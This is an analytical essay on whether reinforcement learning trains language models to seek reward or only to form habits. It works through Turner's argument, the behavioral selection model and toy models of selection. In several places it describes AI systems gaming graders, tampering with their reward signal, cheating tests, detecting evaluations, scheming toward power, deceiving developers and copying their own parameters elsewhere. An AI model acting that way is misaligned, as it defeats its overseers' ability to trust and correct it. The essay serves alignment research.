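A *reinforced habit* is a disposition that reward has strengthened but that doesn't refer to reward. The simplest habits connect a situation to an action. *The behavioral selection model* uses Turner's example of a robot that grabs trash whenever its trash detector fires near the center of its view.

A habit in this sense can be complex and deliberate, unlike a habit in everyday speech. A model might spend hours planning how to make a program correct, testing alternatives and abandoning those that fail. If none of this depends on what the grader rewards, it is still a habit. A habit can also be very general. One commenter on *Physics of RL*, a 2026 blog post on when reward-seeking should emerge, observed that arithmetic probably carries over to many tasks without being reward-seeking.

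Habits can also be harmful. Skipping difficult tests is one example, and *The behavioral selection model* warns that some combinations of reinforced motives could lead an AI to seize power if it had the chance.

Reward-seeking differs from a habit in what the disposition refers to. Reward can strengthen either one, so how a disposition arose doesn't distinguish them. The two can also combine in practice. Redwood Research notes that an AI that seeks reward needn't reason about reward at every step, since it can reuse earlier conclusions. For example, a model might have worked out long ago that graders favor passing tests, and now aim to pass tests automatically. If the model drops this routine on learning that the grader has changed, the routine was serving reward, but if it continues anyway, the routine is now only a habit.

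### Foresight, tampering and beliefs about the grader

*Physics of RL* loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that, across many environments, habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts accordingly. In the comments, the post's author explained that the intended contrast was between taking actions that lead to high reward and thinking about the grading process to optimize for it. A commenter objected that this merges two separate distinctions: whether the AI plans ahead, and whether it treats the grading process as fixed or as part of the world that it can change.

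The commenter illustrated this with an AI that earns reward based on a user's heart rate, sleep and step count:

| | Treats grading as fixed | Treats grading as something to change |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Carries out a plan to force the user into endless exercise | Carries out a plan to seize control of its own reward signal |
| Doesn't plan ahead | Stumbles on mild pressure that works, and reinforcement builds it up into threats | Stumbles on tampering, and reinforcement makes it routine |

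The objection is right that these two distinctions are independent, but Højmark and colleagues' definition draws a third, which is whether beliefs about the grader guide behavior. The coding model that picks its style to suit the grader is a reward-seeker, even though it has no plan beyond the current program and no intention of changing how grading works. A model can also plan far ahead for the user's health without considering its grader. The author's replies suggest that the post was about this third distinction. The author also left open how a model might conceive of reward, whether as what the grader wants, as what will update its weights or as a number in memory.

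### Hard cases

*Physics of RL* mentions a policy that has memorized a lookup table with the best action for every training environment. The policy earns the maximum reward, but it has no beliefs about the grader that could change its answers, so it isn't a reward-seeker. It might still qualify as a reward optimizer within the training environments if some of them offered a choice between reward and the task, because its entry for each such choice would be the action that earns more reward.

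A large enough lookup table could imitate reward-seeking. It might contain one answer for prompts in which the grader is said to prefer even numbers and another for prompts in which it is said to prefer odd ones. An experimenter who varied only the prompt would see the answers track the grader's stated preferences. The definition therefore requires a representation of the grader as well as the right pattern of behavior.

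Responses B and C from the running example both solve the programming task, but in C the model reasons about the grader first. Reward-seeking is defined for policies, not for single responses, so C can't be classified on its own. Suppose an experimenter makes the model believe either that the grader rewards comments in code or that it penalizes them. In samples of type C, the model adds comments 90 percent of the time under one belief and 10 percent under the other. If nothing else changes and C makes up 5 percent of samples, $S$ is $0.05 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 0.04$. If the program in C would have been the same without the reasoning, $S$ is zero.

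B samples can have the same dependence, because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down. If half of the B samples depended on those beliefs to the same degree, they would add $0.225 \times 0.8 = 0.18$ and raise $S$ to 0.22, so most of the reward-seeking would be in responses that never mention a grader.

A model may also write "to get higher reward, I should do X" as *a figure of speech*. Turner distinguishes four readings of such a line, which the definition classifies differently:

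| Reading | Is it reward-seeking? |
|---|---|
| Loose language, with "reward" meaning "doing well" | No |
| A pattern copied from training text in which AI systems talk about reward | Only if the words go on to affect the answer |
| Reward as a means to some other goal | Yes, instrumental |
| Reward as an end in itself | Yes, terminal |

The copied pattern is the least obvious of these. Each token depends on the text before it, so a copied phrase about reward can influence the rest of the response. If the model's beliefs about the grader then affect what it writes, the model is seeking reward by this definition, even though it began by only imitating.

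*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) takes some of this ambiguity into account. In one of its tests, the user claims to be one of the assistant's graders, and a second model reads the assistant's private reasoning. The second model records separately whether the assistant mentions the grader, gives the grader as a reason to answer, or suspects a test. But the stated reason may not be what produced the answer. A model can also reason about its overseers at length and then ignore or defy them, which Højmark and colleagues call metagaming without reward-seeking.

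A harder case is a model that tries to do what an ideal grader would reward. *Physics of RL* suggests that a reward-seeker might behave well in unfamiliar situations if it considered what a good reward model would reward there. Whether this counts as reward-seeking depends on what the model does when it learns that the actual grader has a flaw, such as accepting programs that merely print the expected outputs. If the model exploits the flaw, it is following the actual grader, but if it still writes a real solution, it is following a standard of good work that it happens to describe as a grader. A model could also follow the actual grader when there is one and the ideal grader otherwise. It would then be a reward-seeker in training but could still behave well in deployment.

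Finally, *a helpful model with a mistaken belief* can act almost exactly like a reward-seeker. *Demand Characteristics* (2026) opens with a partly fictional account by a guard in the Stanford Prison Experiment, who behaved cruelly because that seemed to be what the researchers wanted. Redwood Research describes a similar AI that sees itself as a helpful assistant but has learned from training that users want whatever earns reward. When its beliefs about the grader change, its beliefs about users change too, and so does its behavior, so $S$ has to keep beliefs about users fixed. If the assistant learned that the grader rewards printed answers but the user wants a real program, it would write the real program, whereas a reward-seeker would print the answers.

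## The argument from the update rule to habits, premise by premise

In the update formulas, the grader's number multiplies a gradient and has no further role. The model that wrote the response never receives it. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* builds on this observation to argue that reinforcement learning produces habits and not a desire for reward. Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, restates part of Turner's essay in simpler terms. Their argument has four premises:

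1. Reward enters training only as a multiplier on the gradients of sampled responses.
2. Training therefore strengthens whatever produced the rewarded samples.
3. Training can strengthen a process that aims at reward only if that process already helped to produce some samples.
4. Such processes are absent or rare when reinforcement learning begins.

Turner's example is a robot that earns reward for putting trash in a can. While it does this, its network is processing trash and cans, so the updates strengthen trash-handling. The robot might later learn that a person delivers the reward by pressing a button. If the robot pressed the button, it would only become more inclined to press it again, and its training has given it no reason to want that. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid suggesting pleasure.

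Turner expects that reward won't be a trained agent's primary goal, but allows that it may be a weaker, secondary one. Ringer goes further and considers it obvious that no learned goal will be "get more reward", because the model isn't shown the reward.

### Reward as a multiplier

The first premise is correct for REINFORCE, GRPO and filtered fine-tuning. Ringer asks the reader to imagine being a conscious model in training, which wakes up with no memories, takes some actions, falls unconscious and wakes up again slightly altered. Ringer also compares training to breeding from the dogs that sit on command, without ever giving a dog a biscuit.

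The comparison with breeding is loose, because a breeder doesn't need to know which genes make a dog sit, whereas a gradient step uses each parameter's effect on the probability of the response. But the comparison still illustrates that reward acts on the model from outside.

There are exceptions. PPO usually needs a value network to predict expected reward, and this network often shares layers with the policy. Training then adjusts the shared layers to predict reward as well as to choose tokens, so the network also learns about reward. The model's input can also contain information about reward, as when a coding agent runs the tests and reads the results before submitting its work.

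Even without these exceptions, Ringer's stronger conclusion wouldn't follow. Reward-seeking, as defined earlier, requires beliefs about the grader, and a model can have those without ever receiving a reward. It may have read about reinforcement learning, or it may find a folder of tests and infer what they are for. Similarly, people care about their reputation after death, though they will never observe it.

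### What an update strengthens

Turner's essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that led to it. In November 2022, Turner retracted this as untrue in general and wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.

Suppose a policy chooses between two programming styles, $f$ and $g$, and only $f$ earns reward. It picks $f$ with probability

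$$p = \sigma(w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2).$$

The feature $a_1$ is 1 when $f$ suits the user's problem. The feature $a_2$ is 1 when the model believes the grader rewards $f$, and −1 when it believes the grader rewards $g$. Both are 1 throughout training. At the start $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, so the model's belief about the grader has no effect on what it writes.

The expected reward is $p$, and its gradient is

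$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial w_i} = p(1-p)\,a_i.$$

Both weights therefore get the same push, 0.197 at the start, although only the first feature influenced the choice. By the time $p$ reaches 0.99, $w_1$ has grown to 2.80 and $w_2$ to 1.80. If an experimenter now makes the model believe that the grader rewards $g$, and changes nothing else, the probability of $f$ falls to 0.73. The measure of reward-seeking, $S$, has risen from 0 to 0.26, although none of the early samples came from reward-seeking.

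This refutes the second premise as stated. An update can strengthen a feature that was active and could have made the response more likely, whether or not it did. The example assumes that the belief is active whenever the model works, and that gradients change its influence as easily as the task's. If $a_2$ had been 0 during training, $w_2$ would not have changed.

The same arithmetic also supports Turner in asking why an agent that puts away trash in a blue room should come to care about reward and not about blue walls. If $a_2$ stood for a blue wall, it would get exactly the same push, so the update rule doesn't favor reward over anything else that accompanies success.

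Varied tasks could favor reward-focused thinking. Across a hundred rooms of different colors, success no longer correlates with blue walls but still correlates with the grader's approval. Turner concedes that a broad curriculum might reinforce reward-focused thinking on both mazes and sonnets, while the skills for each are reinforced only in their own domain. Redwood Research makes a similar point about any pattern that applies widely.

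### Can training create a reward-directed process?

The third premise has some support, because training doesn't directly reinforce a response the model never produces. For example, a model that never tampers with its grader in training is never rewarded for tampering. Turner therefore recommends keeping a reward button away from an AI until the AI can foresee what pressing the button would do to it.

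But internal processes differ from responses. A network with random parameters has no procedure for adding numbers, yet training gradually builds one. Turner's footnotes defend the weaker claim that updates more easily extend what a network already does. For example, an animal that runs from wolves can readily learn to run from bears. This is a plausible claim about how networks tend to learn, but it doesn't follow from the update rule.

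In the same way, training can build a process that tracks reward. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent. A simple network with no input, trained with REINFORCE while the left machine is the better one, learns to pull left. If someone swaps the machines after training, the network keeps pulling left out of habit, as the argument predicts.

A second network also trains with REINFORCE, but its input includes its past pulls and payouts, and the machines occasionally change places during training. The best policy is to track which machine is currently better. Suppose the evidence so far makes it 99 percent likely that the left one is better. Each loss on the left divides the odds by four, from 99 to 1 down to about 1.5 to 1 after three losses and 0.4 to 1 after four. If we ignore the chance of another swap in the meantime, a well-trained network should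 switch after the fourth loss in a row, with no further change to its parameters.

Researchers call this *meta-learning*, because one learning algorithm produces a policy that itself learns. Reward was only a multiplier for both networks, and neither started with a process for tracking payouts. The second network developed one because its tasks required it and its input made it possible.

The second network is an imperfect example of reward-seeking, because it would follow the displayed payouts even if they were wrong, much like the AI that pursues the number in a log file. Still, its behavior is very different from a habit of pulling left.

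In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. These methods update the policy without using a model of the environment to predict the consequences of actions. Reinforcement learning for language models is mostly model-free in this sense. But the restriction is on the training algorithm, and a model-free algorithm can still produce a policy that predicts and plans, as in the example of the second slot-machine player. Response C in the running example also contains a small written plan.

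### Systems that search

Some systems search for high reward while in use. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, combines a network that evaluates positions with a search through possible moves. The search favors moves with a high estimated chance of winning, and winning was rewarded in training.

People disagree about whether this makes reward the goal of the whole system. Turner argues that the network learned its evaluations from past rewards, so it may be tracking something that merely correlated with them, and that adding a search doesn't change this. Critics answer that a long enough search replaces the network's guesses with the real outcomes of games, so any such errors disappear. They also point out that when these programs are ahead, they give up pieces or territory to make the win safer, which makes sense if only winning counts, regardless of the margin.

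The critics seem right about positions where the search reaches the end of the game. In other positions, the choice depends partly on learned estimates, and Turner's point still applies.

A simpler case is a program that draws 16 responses from a language model and returns the one with the highest reward-model score. The program as a whole maximizes the score over those 16 responses, but the policy inside it that wrote them may not be optimizing for it. When a program samples only one response from a fine-tuned model, the program does no search of its own, so any planning has to happen inside the network or in the text it writes.

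### What a pretrained model already knows

The claim that reward-directed thinking is rare at the start of training fits a robot that begins with a random network. Turner says the essay doesn't analyze reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model.

Turner had argued that an agent would have to start caring about reward early in training for reward to become its main goal, and that it wouldn't know about reward that early. People, for example, come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. Turner has since withdrawn this argument, because language models learn what reward is from their pretraining text, before any reinforcement learning. By the essay's own logic, reinforcement learning could then strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has.

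Turner now gives two more reasons to think that reward could become a model's goal. Pretraining text contains the stereotype that clever AIs always pursue reward, and a model that represents itself as a clever AI might behave accordingly. Giving a language model a chosen priority, such as pursuing reward, also looks easier than Turner had thought. Turner still predicts that standard training won't turn a model into a reward optimizer unless developers try to make one.

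A model can know about reward without acting on that knowledge, and it is hard to say how often models act on it when reinforcement learning begins. The o3 checkpoints that often reasoned about graders don't settle this, because they came from partway through a training run.

If reward-directed responses are merely rare, there is a different argument for habits. In the running example, exact policy-gradient steps crowd out C because B earns the same reward and is more common. This argument holds even if the model knows about reward, but it assumes that reward-directed responses earn no more than the others. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training from human feedback, rejects that assumption in a comment on the essay. He expects policies that choose actions for their expected reward to outperform policies that just try to do the task.

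### Imitating someone who has a goal

There is also a more general objection to reasoning from the form of the update. *If the data come from someone with a goal, supervised learning can transmit the goal.*

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on programs by an author who cares only about pleasing a grader. The users don't mind whether programs have comments. The author includes comments 90 percent of the time when the grader likes them and 10 percent of the time when the grader doesn't. Each prompt includes whether the grader likes comments, which is the case in half of the examples. Every example has a weight of one, and the training uses no rewards.

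A model that ignores the grader can do no better than give comments a probability of 0.5, so its average log-likelihood for that choice is −0.69. A model that takes the grader into account can reach −0.33. Supervised fine-tuning therefore pushes toward the second model, whose $S$ is 0.8. (A table of memorized prompts could produce the same answers, but it would fail on new descriptions of the grader.)

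The weighted log-likelihood formula thus applies whether the training samples come from a reward-seeker, someone devoted to users or a simple routine. The update may be only supervised learning, but it doesn't follow that the model has only habits.

For the same reason, supervised methods on graded samples aren't safer just because they look more like ordinary imitation. Filtered fine-tuning keeps C whenever the program passes the tests, as reinforcement learning would. In the running example, a full fit to the filtered samples doubles C's probability, while exact policy-gradient steps displace C with other responses, so the method that looks more supervised leaves the model reasoning about the grader more often. The result depends on which samples there are, how training weights them and how long it runs.

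Max H, who writes about AI alignment, describes a captive whom aliens train to predict the next word of alien text. After each mistake, they operate on the captive's brain to make the correct answer more likely next time. One day an instructor leaves the answer key in view, and the captive copies from it to avoid more surgery. The aliens mistakenly conclude that the captive has become superb at prediction.

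Max H tells this story to show why a trained system might not value its training score for its own sake, just as the captive surely doesn't. But the captive does pursue the score as a means of avoiding surgery, even though the training is plain supervised learning. The story can't show that a model would do the same, because the captive already wants to avoid surgery when the training starts, while a model would have to get a goal like that from its training.

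### Does reinforcement learning produce reward maximizers by definition?

The opposite argument also starts from the form of the method. Its premise is the textbook definition Turner quotes, in which reinforcement learning is learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Its conclusion is that a successfully trained agent is trying to maximize that signal.

The inference confuses three properties a policy can have. A policy is *optimized for* reward if training adjusted it to earn more reward, *optimal for* reward if no other policy would earn more, and *optimizing for* reward if it chooses actions in order to get reward. Only the last is a motive. A key, for example, is shaped to open a lock and may do so perfectly, but it has no motive to open it.

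Turner makes a similar point about evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but didn't produce people whose main aim is to pass them on. This example shows that selecting for something doesn't always produce a desire for it, though selecting for reward might still sometimes produce a desire for reward.

Convergence theorems, such as the one for reward-weighted regression, show that, under strict conditions, training reaches a policy that earns the maximum reward. They don't show whether that policy seeks reward. Suppose the grader counts how often the letter *e* appears in a response. A policy that simply tends to use the letter *e* and a policy that seeks reward could write identical responses, and the theorem would apply equally to both. Their behavior would differ only if the grader began counting the letter *a* instead, which the theorem doesn't cover.

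An experiment that Ringer discusses shows this gap. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in the video game CoinRun, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to reach it. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right. During training, running right had earned as much reward as going for the coin. The result refutes the argument from definition, since the agent didn't keep doing what would have earned reward. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have a concept of reward.

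The theorems also require far more exploration than real training provides. Turner's example is value iteration, which repeatedly passes the value of each situation back to the situations that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world offered an enormous reward, an agent following the finished policy would cross the world to take it. Real agents never try most of the actions available to them, and Steve Byrnes, a researcher who commented on the essay, points out that perfect exploration would include dropping an anvil on one's own head.

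Christiano and Byrnes disagreed in the comments about how much incomplete exploration helps the case for habits. Christiano argued that incomplete exploration would leave an agent pursuing the task instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice. Byrnes replied that they might match in the first few examples, and that an agent that had come to like the task could then deliberately avoid experiences that would change its goals.

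Lukas Finnveden distinguished two cases in his reply. If the only way to earn undeserved reward is to seize control of the reward process, an agent might never do it in training, and Byrnes's story is plausible. It is less plausible if the reward is always slightly wrong. With human feedback, for example, a model can almost always do a little better by working out what the rater will like. Byrnes answered that a slightly higher reward doesn't necessarily determine which policy the model learns, because other features of the training algorithm can favor a different one. Finnveden's second case seems closer to how developers train language models today, at least when people or other models grade the outputs.

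Where Turner claims that an agent won't try to maximize reward, Byrnes would also have said only that it won't *necessarily* do so, and the update rule supports this softer version.

### How much the reframing adds

Turner also concludes that a reward function is a schedule of reinforcement, not a statement of what is good, and that developers should ask how it will change the network. This conclusion doesn't depend on predictions about motives, and it seems right as practical advice. Developers sometimes reward intermediate steps that they don't value in themselves, because doing so helps a model learn.

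Some researchers doubt that the point was new. Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper on trained systems with their own goals, commented that the paper's account of deception already relied on it. Turner replied that the paper still calls the reward function an "objective". Other researchers recall that people in the field were explaining policy gradients as weighted updates by about 2016. They blame the confusion on other causes, including a habit of studying ideal agents and the example of AlphaGo, which does search for winning moves. Turner answers that people can know the algebra without using it.

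Those researchers also warn against the opposite mistake of concluding that policy gradients can't produce purposeful behavior because they only reweight samples. People made a similar mistake when they dismissed language models as statistical parrots because the models only predict the next word.

Researchers also disagree about a related question, whether to call supervised fine-tuning on a model's own highly rated outputs "reinforcement learning". Some argue that the label fits because repeatedly sampling outputs, rating them and imitating the best ones moves the model toward high reward. Others object that reinforcement learning typically learns which situations are valuable regardless of how the agent reached them, and typically ends up at the single best policy even when the differences in reward are small.

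An agent exploring a house illustrates the first of these features. One run goes from the entrance to a side room and earns 5. Another goes from the entrance through the hall to the cellar and earns 1. A third starts in the hall, goes up to the attic and earns 10. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each situation, can combine these runs, so the agent can learn to go from the entrance through the hall to the attic, a route no run has taken. REINFORCE and fine-tuning on the best runs can't combine them. With either method, an agent at the entrance favors the side room until a run finds the better route by chance.

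By this criterion, REINFORCE is on the same side as filtered fine-tuning, although it is usually called reinforcement learning. The second feature depends on the filter. Repeated rounds converge on the best responses if better responses are more likely to pass, but if every response above a threshold counts equally, training does not favor the best of them. Asking about each of these properties separately, and about whether the samples are fresh, is more useful than arguing about the label, though none of them determines a model's motive.

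### Researchers who pursue reward, and models that game their graders

Max H agrees with the main claims of Turner's essay but points out that reinforcement learning researchers do pursue high reward. They look for methods that produce high-scoring policies efficiently and in many domains. As their methods improve, the policies may look more like reward maximizers. For instance, Max H predicted that in a cheese-finding maze, Dreamer, a general method built for strong performance, would produce a policy closer to a maximizer than the one Langosco and colleagues had trained for research purposes.

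This is a good reason not to assume that the next algorithm will behave like the last one. But researchers compare algorithms by their scores, which don't measure a model's motives, and an algorithm can get the best score by giving the model excellent habits rather than a desire for reward.

Christiano returned to the subject in November 2026, in three public lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that the lectures opened with a warning that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. Part of the worry, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

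Gaming the grading doesn't require a reward motive, and Turner's argument predicts habits such as skipping difficult tests wherever the grader accepts them. Another of Christiano's remarks is harder to reconcile with the argument. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano as saying that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behavior to what they believe the evaluator is looking for. If those beliefs cause the change in behavior, these systems are reward-seeking to some degree under the definition used here, regardless of the update rule. Alternatively, they may have learned to behave differently in anything that resembles a test, without any belief about what the evaluator wants.

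## When selection by reward favors reward-seeking

In the running example, response C, in which the model reasons about the grader, becomes rarer relative to the direct solution B because it earns no more than B and starts out rarer. But reasoning about the grader may earn more, which was Christiano's objection to the argument for habits. Suppose the grader now scores style as well as correctness. B earns 0.8, while C, which tailors its program to the grader, earns 1.0. A still fails and earns nothing.

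### When thinking about the grader pays

With these rewards, as calculated earlier, each full RWR fit multiplies the odds of C to B by 1.25. After $n$ rounds,

$$\frac{\pi_n(C)}{\pi_n(B)} = \frac{1}{9} \times 1.25^n.$$

With exponential weights at temperature 0.1, the factor is $e^{0.2/0.1} \approx 7.4$, and the odds go from 0.11 to 0.82 to 6.1.

| Training | Effect on the odds of C to B | When C overtakes B |
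|---|---|---|
| Full RWR fits | × 1.25 per round | Round 10 |
| Full fits with exponential weights, temperature 0.1 | × 7.4 per round | Round 2 |
| Exact policy-gradient steps of size 1 | Fall at first, then rise | After about 250 steps |
| Full fits of either kind, equal rewards | None | Never |

The factor of 7.4 holds when B earns exactly 0.8 every time. If B instead earns full reward four times out of five and nothing otherwise, its average weight is about 0.8 times C's, and the factor drops back to 1.25.

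Policy-gradient steps at first move the odds in the wrong direction, toward B, as they did when the rewards were equal. C's probability falls to about 0.025 around step 65. At that point B is almost 40 times as common as C, and fewer than one in five batches of eight samples contain a C. Someone who stopped the run at step 100 would probably conclude that training favors the direct solution.

Rarity also slows the policy gradient much more than it slows full RWR fits. If C started out a million times rarer than B, full RWR fits would still put C ahead in round 62, provided that the samples contained it. The policy gradient needs far more than ten times as many steps if C is only ten times rarer.

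Higher-reward policies also displace lower-reward ones in the long run under the exact policy gradient. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* for a mixture of fixed policies whose proportions training can adjust. The share of every component that earns less than the highest reward shrinks to zero. Among components tied for the highest reward, whichever starts out more common keeps gaining on the others, as B gained on C when they earned the same reward.

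*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the AI safety research group Geodesic, uses the same two rewards for a different comparison, between honest attempts at a task and a cheat that always works. Honest attempts earn 0.8 on average, because the model can't solve every problem, and the cheat earns 1.0. If the cheat starts out rare enough, the policy first learns to make honest attempts and switches to cheating only after much more training. When Geodesic simulated training on finite samples, runs from the same starting point ended with different policies, and some learned the cheat from starting points where training with the exact gradient had not yet produced it.

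### A causal graph of selection

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Mallen and Shlegeris extend this reasoning from responses to motives. They call any computation inside a model that affects its actions a *cognitive pattern*. A pattern's influence is how much the model's actions would change without it, and training selects a pattern by increasing its influence. A motive for X is a pattern that favors whatever actions the model believes will lead to X. This definition is meant for predicting behavior and doesn't assume that the network has a separate part for each motive.

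To see which patterns training selects, they draw a graph of what a model's actions cause. For a coding model whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, the main path is

$$\text{actions} \to \begin{array}{c}\text{tests passed}\\ \text{reward-model score}\end{array} \to \text{reward} \to \begin{array}{c}\text{influence in}\\ \text{deployment}\end{array} \to \begin{array}{c}\text{long-term}\\ \text{power}\end{array}$$

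"Influence in deployment" here means the pattern's influence on what the model does once people use it. You can assess a motive by finding what it aims at on the graph and working out whether a model pursuing that aim would also increase the motive's own influence.

Suppose that there are ten tests, one of which is wrong, and that the reward model gives up to five points, two of them for flattering comments. A capable model would then earn the following:

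| What the model pursues | Tests passed | Reward-model score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that solves the user's problem | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Passing tests, right or wrong | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| A patchwork of passing tests and flattering the user | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Reward | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Long-term power | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The last three motives earn the same reward. A *fitness-seeker*, in Mallen and Shlegeris's terms, pursues reward or something else close to the cause of its selection. A *schemer* pursues a later consequence of selection, such as power, and so wants influence only as a means. The patchwork is a *kludge*, a set of narrower drives that together produce the best-scoring behavior.

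The motive developers want comes last in the table because the grader is flawed. Developers can fix the grader, or they can use inoculation prompting, which changes the training instructions to permit what the grader rewards. A model can then follow its instructions and still earn full reward.

Motives that tie in the table may not earn equal reward in practice. A schemer may give up reward for a better route to its goal, such as copying its own parameters to another computer, or mistake a test for a real opportunity and get caught. A patchwork of drives has trouble with new tasks. If the model knows what would earn reward on a new task but has no drive suited to it, training strengthens whichever general motive leads the model to act on that knowledge. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, and then one drive for each would be enough.

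Barzdukas and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can select between whole patterns in a real network, though they built the network for this purpose. They fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", each about half the time. Alice answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and Bob did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on A questions alone, the model almost always called itself Alice, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40 percent to zero. The reward depended only on correct answers, so training had selected the name along with the rewarded behavior.

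### Where each motive starts

When several motives fit training equally well, the outcome depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, meaning everything apart from reward that makes a motive more or less likely. They compare selection to Bayesian updating, where the best prediction combines the prior with the evidence, so the motive that gained most from selection isn't necessarily the most likely one. In the odds formula above, the prior odds are 1/9, and selection multiplies them by $1.25^n$.

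| Consideration | What it favors |
|---|---|
| Models begin by imitating human text | Motives close to those of the pretrained model |
| One general goal may take fewer parameters than many drives | Fitness-seekers and schemers over patchworks |
| A great many long-term goals all lead to scheming | Schemers over fitness-seekers |
| Less reasoning is faster | Patchworks over fitness-seekers, and fitness-seekers over schemers |
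| Reasoning that never changes behavior in training may wither | Fitness-seekers over schemers |
| Developers describe the intended motive to the model | The intended motive |

These considerations conflict, and nobody has measured how much each one matters. One commenter objected that counting goals, as in the third row, proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. The influence of pretraining is the easiest to observe. Mallen and Shlegeris write that many current models probably finish training without using hacks that would have earned more reward, because the models never tried them. They expect pretraining's influence to weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning.

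### How variety can tip the balance

The toy model in *Physics of RL* adds two things to this picture: motives can get better at earning reward, and training on one task can affect another. In each environment (a type of task with its own grader), the model reasons about reward in a fraction $p$ of its samples. Those samples earn $a$ on average, the *reward-seeking skill*, and the others earn $b$, the *local skill*. The expected reward is

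$$R = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

Each of the three quantities is a logistic function of an adjustable score, $p = \sigma(z)$, $a = \sigma(u)$ and $b = \sigma(v)$. For $N$ identical environments, gradient ascent gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = K_z\, \alpha_z\, p(1-p)(a-b),$$

$$\frac{du}{dt} = K_a\, \alpha_a\, p\; a(1-a), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = K_b\, \alpha_b\, (1-p)\; b(1-b).$$

Reasoning about reward becomes more common when it earns more reward than the alternative (first equation). Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it (second and third equations). The constants $\alpha$, called *learnabilities*, set how fast each quantity changes. Each $K$ equals $1 + (N-1)c$, where $c$ is the *transfer*, the fraction of an improvement in one environment that carries over to each of the others.

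In a single environment, a rare tendency to reason about reward can prevail in two ways. It can start with a higher skill, as long as the local skill doesn't catch up too soon, or it can start level or behind and improve fast enough to overtake the local skill. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that improvement could be fast because a model that already aims to score well needs only to learn what the grader rewards, and can then work out how to supply it.

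As an example, suppose every learnability is 1, the reward-seeking skill starts at 0.8, and each local skill starts at 0.5. Suppose also that the tendency to reason about reward and the reward-seeking skill transfer fully between environments, while local skills don't transfer at all, so $K_z = K_a = N$ and $K_b = 1$. If the model initially reasons about reward in 1 percent of samples, this tendency takes over when there are more than about 40 environments. With fewer, the local skills catch up while reasoning about reward is still rare, and it stays rare.

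If the tendency starts at 0.1 percent, it needs about 400 environments. While $p$ is small, $N$ and $p$ affect the equations only through their product, which here has to start above roughly 0.4. A tendency ten times rarer therefore needs ten times as many environments. The post's own calculations give a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, with rarer tendencies requiring more variety.

This result depends on the difference in transfer. If all three quantities transferred equally well, adding identical environments would make them all change faster by the same factor and would never change which side won. Skill at reading graders might well transfer better than a skill like sorting lists, but this is an assumption of the model.

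The post also reports simulations of up to 10,000 environments that differed in their starting points, learnabilities and similarity to one another. The same pattern appeared, assuming that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills.

### Objections and a partial test

The author warns against taking the model's details seriously. It sorts every sample into one of two types, adds up transfers linearly and treats reward-seeking as a single quantity. It keeps the two skills separate, so getting better at programming doesn't improve programming for a grader. The author considers this separation unrealistic and suggests a version in which the reward-seeking skill also benefits from local learning, which would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

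One commenter on *Physics of RL* also wanted its model to include how hard each skill is to learn. If reasoning about reward works everywhere, an AI that learns it could avoid having to learn many local skills. But if it works only when the AI already has the local skill, the AI would have to learn both, and might do better to improve the local skill alone. The *Physics of RL* model can't represent this second case because its two skills are independent.

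Mallen welcomed the idea of learnability, which the behavioral selection model lacked, but doubted that learnability always favors reward-seeking. Reasoning about reward might lead a model to try good strategies sooner, or a drive specific to the task might help it think of the best strategy faster.

Another commenter questioned the post's claim that deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to protect a hidden goal, requires reward-seeking. In the commenter's example, developers want an AI to promote dumbbells, but it learns to promote dumbbells with arms attached. It might then deceive its developers simply because deception leads to more such dumbbells. Another participant replied that a model does have to reason about reward to prevent training from changing its goal.

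The author thinks analyzing existing training runs would be hopelessly difficult, and proposes building small models with known skill gaps and measuring the transfers directly. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues ran roughly this kind of experiment, though not about reward-seeking, in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026). They trained small language models from scratch on puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, usually works but sometimes stops working for good. After two failures, the best move is to switch to the other tool. They controlled how often the training games showed this switch, then applied GRPO.

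The model learned to switch tools on all nine test rules in 53 of 210 runs, on none in 138, and on some in only 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. This supports the toy model's premise that a general pattern can transfer to tasks where a model hasn't practiced it.

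Whether a run learned the switch also depended on how rare it was. When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it, and it became even rarer. With four to eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it. The best predictor of learning was the expected number of groups containing at least one successful switch. With about 35 such groups, a run had even odds of learning it.

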